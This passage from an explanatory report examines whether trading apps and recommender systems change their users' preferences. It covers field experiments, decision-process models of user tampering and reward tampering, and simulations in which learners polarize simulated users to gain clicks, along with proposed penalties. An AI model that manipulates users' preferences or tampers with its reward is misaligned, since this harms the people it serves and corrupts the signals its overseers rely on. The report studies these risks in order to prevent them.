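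The effect of beliefs was strongest among less experienced users, according to the 2026 version of the paper. Someone who watches a film because she now expects to enjoy it has changed her belief about the film, but perhaps not her taste in films. A list of popular stocks could affect new investors in the same way, since they have little other information. But a film recommendation based on a user's own ratings is some evidence of whether she will like the film, while a stock's popularity is very weak evidence of whether it suits her.

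### Social-media feeds and political opinions

Experiments on political content have measured opinions as well as clicks. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they compared balanced recommendations with politically slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's policy views. This is good evidence that brief exposure to them doesn't change the average viewer's mind.

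Longer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found somewhat more. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Some people saw more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and others saw fewer. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. This is a change in what people feel rather than what they want, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last.

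Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological feed or one ranked by X's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative in their opinions on some current issues. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. Their party identification and their hostility toward the other party did not change significantly.

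Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterward, so they kept seeing their posts. This is a simpler explanation than a lasting change in what people wanted. The same could happen on a trading app. Someone who buys volatile stocks from a list still owns them when the list is gone, and each one can keep triggering alerts. Her behavior could persist for months because of what is in her account, even if her preferences never changed.

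### Talking a dilemma through with a chatbot

An experiment with chatbots measured the relative importance people give to different values, which is closer to measuring preferences. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

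Everyone wrote the first piece of advice without AI. For the second, three groups discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Everyone then wrote a third piece of advice, on a new dilemma, again without AI.

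After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the control group did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It came mostly from people placing more importance on success and status, and their reported concern for others did not fall much. One task later, the difference from the control group was close to zero.

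The shift therefore fails the test of persistence, at least on average. But about a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose own scores rose during the last task. The time and the dilemma also changed together, so it is hard to tell whether the change faded or didn't carry over to a different dilemma. New information may have contributed to the effect, since the chatbots could raise points that the fixed text left out. The conversations also took longer than the reading, so the extra thinking might explain some of the effect.

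A temporary shift can still matter if a person makes an important decision while it lasts. Short exposure can sometimes affect values for longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. Some AI advisers with hidden goals are also designed to change values, but the chatbots in this experiment were instructed to stay neutral.

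### What averages and short experiments can miss

A small average effect can mean that everyone changed a little or that a few people changed a lot. In the phone experiment, self-control problems added 48 minutes a day on average, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that the increase was less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Suppose a trading feature raises risk tolerance by one standard deviation in 3% of customers and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is only 0.03 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than any of the trading experiments had. On an app with ten million customers, the feature would have greatly changed what 300,000 people want. Researchers can improve their chances of detecting such an effect by planning in advance to analyze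 the people most likely to be affected, such as first-time investors, and by checking whether extreme scores have become more common.

Short experiments have a different problem, which is that they provide little evidence about how effects build up. If each day on an app raised a person's taste for risk by 0.01 standard deviations, a one-day experiment would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect the change, so it would almost certainly find nothing. If the effect never wore off, it would add up to one standard deviation after 100 days. If a tenth of the accumulated change wore off each day, the total would never rise above 0.1 standard deviations. A one-day experiment can't distinguish between these cases, but a study that measured how quickly the change fades could.

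Longer exposure isn't necessarily worse, since people may get used to alerts and start ignoring them. But it also gives an app that learns from its users more time to adapt to what works on each of them. The YouTube result makes large, immediate changes of opinion unlikely, but it doesn't show what years of recommendations do.

### An experiment that could settle the question for trading apps

Robinhood removed its confetti animation for all users in 2021, which left no comparison group. A better experiment would randomly assign consenting new customers to three versions of the same commission-free app.

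| Group | First 12 months | Next 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No alerts, ranked lists, rewards or celebrations | No change |
| Removed | All of these features | Features switched off |
| Kept | All of these features | No change |

Before anyone opened the app, the researchers would measure risk tolerance by having people choose between lotteries with real prizes. They would do this on a separate website, so that nothing about the app could encourage risky choices. They would also ask what returns people expected and how good they thought they were at trading. With permission, they would collect records of people's pensions and gambling payments. They would repeat these measurements after a year and several times over the following six months.

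The most important comparison is between the removed group and the plain group after the first year. A difference that disappears within days would suggest an effect on attention or mood, while one that shrinks over months, as in the phone experiment, would suggest habit. If the removed group still makes riskier choices than the plain group after six months, not only on the app but also in the lotteries and their pensions, their preferences may have changed.

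To check whether beliefs explain the difference, the researchers would give everyone the same facts, including how their own returns compared with an index fund's, and offer the lotteries again. The lotteries also avoid the problem of leftover stocks in people's accounts, because each choice starts afresh. The researchers would still have to adjust for gains and losses, since people who have lost a lot may take fewer risks simply because they have less to spare.

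Detecting an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people per group. If half of them stopped responding, the researchers would need to start with about 12,500 per group, or 37,500 across three groups. That is 1.5% of the 2.5 million customers who joined Robinhood in 2025. The researchers would have to keep following people who closed their accounts, because the people the features harmed most may be the first to leave.

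Brokers already use these features, so the experiment would mainly withhold them from some customers rather than expose people to something new. The bigger obstacle is that a broker has little to gain from publishing evidence that its app changes what customers want, so a regulator might have to require the study. The experiment would also test the features together, so finding out which ones mattered would require more groups.

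At the start, the researchers could also ask people whether they would want an app to make them keener on trading. After 18 months, they could let everyone choose which features to switch on and compare those choices with the earlier answers. If many people in the group whose features had been removed left them off, that would suggest they didn't endorse what the app had encouraged them to do. If they switched the features back on after saying they wouldn't want an app to make them keener on trading, the app might also have changed what they approve of.

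## Why an optimizing system can gain by changing its users

No study has yet shown that a trading app gives its customers a lasting taste for trading, but a system built to increase trades might gain by doing so. If it would, a system that tries enough ways to increase trades might end up changing its users without anyone planning it. Computer scientists study this with a model called a Markov decision process. They developed most of the argument with news feeds and social media in mind, and it applies to brokers only if certain premises hold.

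### The decision process

A trading app uses the information it has about a customer to choose an action, such as sending a prompt, and then counts the trades that follow. By the time it chooses again, the customer may have changed, partly because of the app's last action. The problem is to choose the actions that produce the most trades over the whole period, which may mean accepting fewer trades now to get more later.

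At each step, the system faces a situation, called the state *s*, and takes an action *a*. The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the probability that state *s*′ comes next if the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The system collects a numerical reward *R* at each step, and the horizon *H* is the number of steps of reward it adds up. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the state can include history, such as how many alerts a customer has already received.

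A trading app acts on its user as well as on a screen and an account. The user's tastes, moods and habits help determine what happens after each action, so the model treats them as part of the environment, just like share prices. If a prompt can change what the user wants, changing it is one of the actions available to the system, and the mathematics doesn't exclude that action unless a designer adds a rule against it.

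### Calm and excited customers

Suppose an app decides once a week whether to prompt a customer, and its reward is the number of trades she makes. She is either calm or excited. A prompt discourages a calm customer from trading that week, but it gets her to watch the market, and by the following week she is excited.

| Customer this week | App's action | Trades this week | Customer next week |
|---|---|---|---|
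| Calm | No prompt | 1 | Calm |
| Calm | Prompt | 0 | Excited |
| Excited | No prompt | 1 | Calm |
| Excited | Prompt | 2 | Excited |

If the customer starts out calm and the app never prompts her, she makes *H* trades in *H* weeks. If the app always prompts her, she makes none in the first week and two in each later week, for a total of 2(*H* − 1). Both policies produce two trades over two weeks. Prompting produces four trades instead of three over three weeks, and 102 instead of 52 over a year.

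We can check that no other schedule does better by working backward from the last week. In that week, an excited customer makes two trades and a calm one, left alone, makes one. With two weeks left, an excited customer will make four trades and a calm one will make two, whether or not the app prompts her now. With three weeks left, leaving a calm customer alone yields one trade now and two later, while prompting her yields none now and four later. With three or more weeks left, the app therefore does best by exciting her immediately and keeping her excited.

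Many systems have no fixed end date. They multiply each later week's reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every week of delay. Never prompting is then worth 1/(1 − γ) and always prompting is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so prompting is worth more whenever γ is more than one half. Even a system that gives little weight to the distant future can meet this condition, because a trade next week only has to count for more than half as much as a trade this week.

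A myopic system, which counts only this week's trades, leaves a calm customer alone because she makes one trade without a prompt and none with one. It prompts an excited customer because the prompt raises her trades from one to two, and this keeps her excited. Suppose that market news excites 5% of calm customers every week. Without prompts, the excitement lasts a week, so about 5% of customers are excited at any time. With the myopic system, anyone who becomes excited stays that way, so about 93% of customers are excited after a year, even though the system never gave up a trade to bring this about. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar side effect in a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment. It may show more and more short, fast videos and gradually shorten people's attention spans.

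An A/B test can also lead a company to adopt prompts without anyone planning ahead. If a company prompts a random half of its calm new customers for eight weeks, those customers make 14 trades each and the others make eight. The company keeps the prompts, perhaps without learning why they worked. In a one-week test, the prompted customers would have made no trades and the others one each, so the company would have dropped the prompts. The length of the test therefore plays the same role as the horizon. The result also depends on the mix of customers. If 60% are already excited, prompted customers average 1.2 trades even in a one-week test, compared with 1 for the others, and giving the prompts to everyone then excites the remaining 40%.

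Excitement in this example is more like a mood or a weak habit than a preference in the strict sense, because it disappears after one week without a prompt. If a prompt instead gave the customer a permanent taste for trading, she would make exactly the same trades as long as the prompts kept coming, and the system would collect the same reward. The reward would therefore not favor a passing change over a lasting one, and nobody could tell from the trading records which one the system had caused until the prompts stopped.

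### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this worry about social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and again in a World Economic Forum interview, *What is AI?* (2022). A system that maximizes clicks could send people things that interest them, but Russell argues that it can get more clicks with “a chain of content that turns them into somebody else”, someone more likely to click on whatever comes next.

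A system can gain from changing a user by making her keener on what it offers or easier to predict. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) emphasizes predictability. For example, suppose a reader wants politics on a random half of days and sport on the rest. A system that shows her one story a day gets a click half the time. If she comes to want politics nine days out of ten, the system can get a click 90% of the time by always showing politics, even though she is no keener on reading than before. Predictability is probably worth less to a broker, which earns money whichever stock a customer buys. A broker gains mainly from making customers keener to trade.

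Russell said in the interview that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, but he based this on mathematical models and said the companies' data are inaccessible. His claim is therefore a prediction about real platforms rather than an observation of them. He also argued that hundreds of small nudges a day can move people a long way, though whether they do depends on how quickly each nudge wears off.

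His worry extends beyond companies that count clicks to systems built to satisfy people's preferences. Such a system could also score well by changing those preferences into ones that are already satisfied. The users might not complain, because they would believe their new opinions were right.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find which parts of the world a system could gain by influencing. A square represents the system's decision, a diamond represents its reward, and circles represent the other relevant factors. An arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides, and any other arrow means that the first item can affect the second. In the paper's example, a system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

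A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could change its reward by influencing that variable, apart from anything else its decision does. Formally, suppose the variable *X* took the value it would have had under a decision *d*, while the system's actual decision kept all its other effects. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, this substitution would change the expected total reward for some *d*.

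Over three weeks, the trading app's best policy for a customer who starts calm produces 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 trades. Suppose the app still sends the first week's prompt and gets zero trades that week, but the customer is calm in the second week, as she would have been without the prompt. The app can then get at most two trades from her over the remaining two weeks, so the total falls from four to two. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her excitement. A one-week optimizer has no such incentive, because her condition next week doesn't affect this week's trades.

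Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows this kind of incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to that variable and on to the reward. Even with such a path, the incentive may be zero, depending on the probabilities and rewards. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so it would look the same for an app whose prompts led to only one extra trade every ten years.

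A system can also change people without an incentive to do so, as the one-week optimizer does when it keeps customers excited. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "stable" if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut under random handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But a system could do harm just by showing someone the content that interests her most, if that content also happens to radicalize her.

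### Two definitions of user tampering

In the invented example, the app could look up whether a customer was calm or excited, but real systems have only records of what people did. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) illustrates this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to open an article about national politics next.

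Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's interests to the decision process as a hidden variable. The system's recommendations can change these interests, which affect later clicks, and those clicks determine the system's reward. They then define user tampering in two steps.

User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some point, meaning that it can change them and that some change would raise its expected reward. Even when tampering is learnable, the system may never learn to do it.

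A system *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect users' later interests.

In the trading example, a system with an eight-week horizon prompts calm customers. If prompts couldn't excite anyone, prompting a calm customer would produce no trades in any week, and the same system would leave her alone. It therefore exploits user tampering. The one-week optimizer acts the same way whether or not prompts can excite customers, so it doesn't exploit user tampering, even though it may keep people excited for months.

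Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their definition for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards by trial and error, but the same comparison applies to a company that runs A/B tests. Over eight weeks in the real world, the prompts lead to 14 trades, compared with eight without them. In the hypothetical world, they lead to none, compared with eight without them. A company can therefore exploit user tampering in this sense without an algorithm that plans ahead or an employee who understands why the prompts work.

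The definition is broad because Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. It could cover a system that profits by telling people something true and useful, or an app that gets beginners interested in index funds because satisfied investors stay longer.

It is also hard to apply to a live product, because nobody can retrain the system on real people whom it can't influence. Researchers can do this with simulated users, and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's own simulation, a simple learning algorithm exploited tampering. Even in simulation, two training runs can produce slightly different policies by chance, so a careful test would compare many runs.

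### Why tampering with users is not tampering with the score

A system can also raise its reward by interfering with how its reward is calculated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid world in which the intended task is to collect diamonds and not rocks. The system can change how much rocks and diamonds are worth by stepping on certain squares. The highest-scoring plan is to make both valuable and then collect everything.

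A trading app would tamper with its reward function if it altered the software that counts trades so that each trade counted twice. When a prompt excites a customer into trading more, the count stays accurate. The prompt changes how she will respond to the app's next action, and the transition function *T* describes that response. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore classify user tampering as tampering with transitions.

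Everitt and colleagues had suggested a different classification, in which the user is part of the scoring. If social media algorithms are meant to provide useful content but influence users' emotions to get more likes, they are already tampering with their reward process. Which classification fits depends partly on what the score is for. If a platform counts likes as a sign that its content is useful, changing the people who give the likes makes that sign less reliable. But a broker that counts trades because they bring in revenue still gets the revenue when it changes its users, so the transition label fits brokers better.

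Several fixes for reward tampering depend on a fixed target. For example, a system can treat the designers' intended reward as an unknown fact and try to learn it. It then has no reason to tamper with the target, because nothing it does can change what they intended. A user's interests aren't fixed in this way, because the system's recommendations can change them.

These fixes also assume that the hidden target doesn't affect what happens next in the environment, but users' hidden interests do, because they help determine the next click. Designers could keep clicks out of the system's records, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the algorithm then couldn't learn which recommendations work.

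In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would have made. This idea might carry over to the trading example, where a model of the calm customer would predict no trades after a prompt, so the app would get no reward for exciting her. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on her own would still rarely see political content. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate the changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

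Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the changes a system causes by adding up, over time, the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. When preferences are hidden, they suggest comparing what people would do in the same situation. The result can depend on which situation is chosen. Calm and excited customers both make one trade in a week without a prompt, so the measure would show no difference, but in a week with a prompt, calm customers make no trades and excited customers make two.

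### Can a broker's app change its customers?

An app gains from user tampering only if it can change its customers and the changed customers bring in more reward. A system can learn to tamper only if its optimizer can also detect that changing customers increases reward.

The argument requires only that some change in the user, not necessarily a lasting preference, carries over from one of the system's decisions to the next. A burst of trading that fades within an hour, like the one Moss found after Robinhood's alerts, would be over before a system that decides once a week made its next decision. A habit would be enough. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had been paid to use their apps less were still using them less six weeks after the payments stopped. So an app could plausibly change its customers enough for the argument to work, though no trading study has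 shown this.

Users may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. In the model, recommendations have no direct effect on these users' opinions in the long run. How much this protects people in general depends on how many notice the drift and mind it.

Prompting can be profitable even when some customers resist it. Over eight weeks, it still pays unless more than six in seven calm customers switch off notifications for good after the first prompt and go back to one trade a week. If they close their accounts instead, the threshold falls to three in seven. An easy way to turn off prompts may therefore protect the customers who use it while leaving the company with a good reason to keep prompting everyone else.

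A lasting change in behavior may also come from a change in the system rather than in the customer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, explains how. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a topic rarely shows it to her, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. A temporary campaign makes it show her the topic, she responds, and the recommender keeps showing it after the campaign ends, even though her taste may not have changed. If a broker promoted options for a month and some customers kept trading them, we would need to check whether the app had also changed what it showed them.

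### Do changed customers pay more?

In the example, an excited customer trades twice as much as a calm one, but a much smaller difference would be enough. If an excited customer makes *e* trades a week when prompted, always prompting yields *e*(*H* − 1) trades, which is more than *H* whenever *e* is greater than *H*/(*H* − 1). Over eight weeks, an excited customer needs to trade only about 14% more than a calm one, and over a year, 2% more is enough.

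This premise probably holds for many brokers in the short run, because their revenue usually rises with trading. A customer who developed a taste for options would be especially valuable to Robinhood.

The gain from prompting is less certain in the long run, because heavy traders may lose money and leave. Suppose an excited customer makes 102 trades in total and quits after one year, while a calm one stays for three years and makes 156. A broker relying on an eight-week A/B test would still choose prompting, and would lose business as a result. A longer horizon can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to change users, because the system has more time to benefit from the change but must also count what it loses when those users leave.

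### Can the optimizer find out?

To learn that an early prompt leads to later trades, the optimizer has to keep trying long enough to record those trades, and it has to credit them to the prompt. A learning algorithm that prompts a calm customer once, records zero trades and never tries again will miss the benefit.

Large companies have enough customers to detect small effects. Suppose the number of trades per customer over eight weeks has a standard deviation of 30, and prompting adds half a trade on average. A test would need about 56,500 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Less than 5% of the customers who joined Robinhood in 2025 would fill both groups.

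Some social media systems already take later rewards into account. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning and that researchers had found it increased engagement more than methods that consider only the next response. This shows that optimizers that could gain by changing users exist, but it doesn't show that they have learned to do so.

It is unclear whether this premise holds for brokers, because we don't know how long their A/B tests usually run or whether any broker uses an algorithm that factors in trades months ahead.

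Even if a broker's system sent prompts that reduced trading at first and increased it later, this alone wouldn't prove user tampering, because the system might be giving up a few trades to learn what each customer already likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison can separate the two explanations, at least in a simulation. A system that was only learning about its customers would send the same prompts in a world where prompts couldn't change what they like.

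## Simulations of systems that learn to shift preferences

In a simulation, researchers know what every user wants at every moment, which nobody can know on a real app. Three studies from 2020 to 2023 used simulated users to examine whether ordinary learning algorithms would discover that changing users' preferences helps them meet their objectives, and how to stop the algorithms from doing so. Newer simulations use language models instead of hand-written users.

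### A short-sighted learner inside a selection loop

Designers can make a system myopic so that it gains nothing by investing in changing its users' preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this safeguard can fail when a second process selects among copies of the system.

In a tiny test with no users, a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses half a point immediately but gains a full point in the next round, so it is better over time, much as prompting a calm customer was in the trading example. A myopic learner, which counts only the current round, should defect, and myopic learners on their own nearly always did.

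The researchers then trained up to 1,000 of these learners side by side. Every few rounds, an outer loop replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The rewards and the learners' horizon stayed the same, but in large populations with frequent replacement, many learners ended up cooperating.

One reason is that the outer loop can measure results over a longer period than the learner does. But cooperation also spread when the loop measured only a single round. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the loop compares learners. Krueger and colleagues found that this correlation could lead a myopic learner to cooperate even without an outer loop. A simple algorithm learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen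 to make this possible.

The same thing could happen at a broker. Suppose ten versions of an app have each had their own customers for months, and one version prompts its customers every week. Those customers are all excited and make two trades a week each, while everyone else makes one. Managers who compare a single week's trades will copy the prompting version, even though a one-week test on calm customers would have rejected it.

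Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later reward from its actions. In their test, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. A broker could do something similar by randomly reassigning customers to versions of its app each week. If a tenth of customers get prompts, only a tenth of those will still be excited from the week before, so prompted customers will average 0.2 trades and the others will average 1.

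However, context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always raised that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. When an outer loop selected among 20 such networks, their accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies of the site drifted apart, so what worked in one no longer worked in another.

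Some of the gain came from changing who used the site, which is a selection effect rather than a preference shift. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated. A trading app could likewise raise its average trades per customer by boring cautious investors until they left.

### Profiling, polarizing and collecting clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their system a long horizon from the start. It recommended 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. Each of the five simulated users began with a fixed chance of clicking on articles from each source.

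| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These users' preferences changed according to one rule. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on her own side's articles rose by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

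The system used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation and corrects the estimates through trial and error. It had data on how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, but not on which of the five users was seeing them.

With left-wing users, the system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the users were now much more eager to read. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy but swapped left and right. It also used this strategy on new users whose click probabilities it had not encountered in training.

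The middle phase increases the total number of clicks. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing articles clicks on 12 of 30 on average. Suppose each right-wing article she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.08. Eight right-wing articles then raise that chance from 40% to about 74%, and she clicks about 17 times over the whole session.

The polarization rule didn't apply to the centrist, so provoking her had no benefit for the system, and it mostly showed her what she already liked. This makes her a useful control. The system showed opposing articles to the users they would change but rarely to her, which is good evidence that it was exploiting the change and not just experimenting.

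Tampering brought in surprisingly few extra clicks, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the system with a crude policy that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. It got a similar number of clicks. It also polarized people a little by accident, since about three of its ten random articles came from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because of the similar scores, since the system kept converging on the manipulative strategy when a milder one would have done nearly as well. But the scores also suggest that a company might lose little by ruling that strategy out.

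### Forecasting a shift and penalizing it

To rule out such strategies, a company first has to know how its system would change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed learning this from old records before launching a new recommender.

Their method needs a log of each list of items users saw and what they picked from it. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her current preferences. A formula converts the estimate into a prediction of what she will pick next, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's real picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose the next list, use the network to simulate the user's pick, add both to her history, and repeat.

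The researchers have to supply the formula that links preferences to choices. Without it, they can't tell from the records whether a person's taste has changed or the person has become less careful in choosing. Their estimates were still good when the formula was moderately wrong, but larger errors made them worse.

One test of the method used simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. An item scored 1 if it pointed in the same direction as the user's taste and −1 if it pointed in the opposite direction. Users started near 130 degrees and gradually adopted tastes that they expected their feed to satisfy. They also chose more consistently when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and most consistently near 270, which made users near 270 the easiest to please.

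With a random feed, users mostly drifted toward 80 degrees. A recommender with a long horizon drove them to 270 degrees instead, and a myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues defined "safe shifts", changes they were willing to trust. They used two reference points, the user's starting preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a random feed. The penalty is the gap between how well the recommended items suit her current tastes and how well they would suit her at each reference point. If *E* is her engagement now, and *E*₀ and *E*ᵣ are the scores of the same items judged by her starting and random-feed tastes, the system maximizes

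*E* − ν₁(*E* − *E*₀) − ν₂(*E* − *E*ᵣ),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. With both at one third, this is the plain average of the three scores, and Carroll and colleagues did weight the three equally. A system can no longer do well just by replacing someone's tastes with ones that are easier to satisfy, because two-thirds of its score depends on tastes it didn't create.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with starting tastes | Fit with random-feed tastes |
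|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by showing people things that, on balance, their earlier selves would not have liked. The penalty reversed this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. Engagement with the penalty was only 8% lower than with the myopic recommender without one.

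These figures come from a system trained with complete information about how the simulated users change. When the researchers instead used the learned network to train and evaluate recommenders, the penalized one still scored higher. But the network predicted a combined score of 7.17 for the unpenalized one, whose true score was 3.36. A company relying on that forecast would underestimate the harm.

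The penalty also applies to good changes. If someone comes to love opera through her recommendations, the penalty applies because her preferences have moved away from both reference points. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations in which tying AI systems more tightly to people's past preferences consistently made the population worse off, although quickly updating the systems' models of users could offset some of the loss. Kanwal and Tran suggest a fixed budget for how far a system may shift someone in total, along with a limit on each step. Unlike a penalty, a budget can't be outweighed by extra engagement, but it allows some change without penalty.

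### Language models as users

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to play the users, so they don't have to write a rule for how opinions change. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users who posted about remote work and updated their opinions after reading each other's posts. Some runs added a recommender that connected similar users or showed them each other's posts. Opinions were measured on a scale from −1 to 1, and their final variance was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Part of this increase came from users reading more posts. When users read the same number of posts with and without recommendations, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

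Those recommenders followed fixed rules and had no reward to maximize, so the result shows how a system can shift opinions as a by-product. It is not evidence about whether a system would learn to shift them.

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did use a recommender that learns, and trained its simulated users on real Twitter data. The recommender earned reward when users with opposing views on anti-abortion legislation interacted without toxic language. It raised the share of such interactions from 4% to 56%. The average opinion also moved from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 (against the legislation) to 1 (in favor), although the reward favored neither side. The recommender learned from the reaction to each recommendation and did not plan ahead, so this shift too looks like a by-product. It could also be partly chance, since a simpler learning method with the same goal moved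 the average only to 0.03.

Language models bring their own biases to simulations of users. In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' tests, simulated users who read an opposing message moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. One model also drifted slightly toward positive opinions overall and another toward negative ones. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that when simulated users were made more active, they also started choosing items further from their assigned tastes, whereas active people in real data tend to be stricter raters. An experimenter could easily mistake such an artifact for a preference shift.

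### Did the researchers build in the answer?

The main objection to all this work is that the researchers wrote the rules that reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarize people, and their system learned to use those articles to polarize people. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so their result largely confirms that tampering was the best policy in their simulation. Krueger and colleagues say that users on their news site change "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Mathematical proofs are open to the same objection. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) proves that putting too much weight on engagement can make opinions grow without limit, but only for users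 who behave as its equations assume.

The usual reply is that the studies test what systems can learn and were not meant to measure how often real systems do it. For example, nobody programmed the Q-learner to profile users or annoy them on purpose. It learned a strategy that sacrifices clicks early on, using only click counts. Krueger and colleagues' result is even less predictable, because their learners were supposed to ignore the future.

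This reply seems right, but it is a large concession, because whether tampering is worth learning depends on numbers that the researchers picked, most importantly how long a change lasts. If the system first shows the strong-left user a right-wing article, it loses 0.3 expected clicks. If the article's effect is permanent, as in the simulation, it has to raise her later click probability by about 2.6% to make up for that loss. If a tenth of the effect wears off with each later article, the required increase is about 8%. If half wears off each time, it is 38%, which is hard to believe of a single article. The experiments on real people found mostly small or fading effects, so a simulation with permanent ones probably overstates the gain from tampering.

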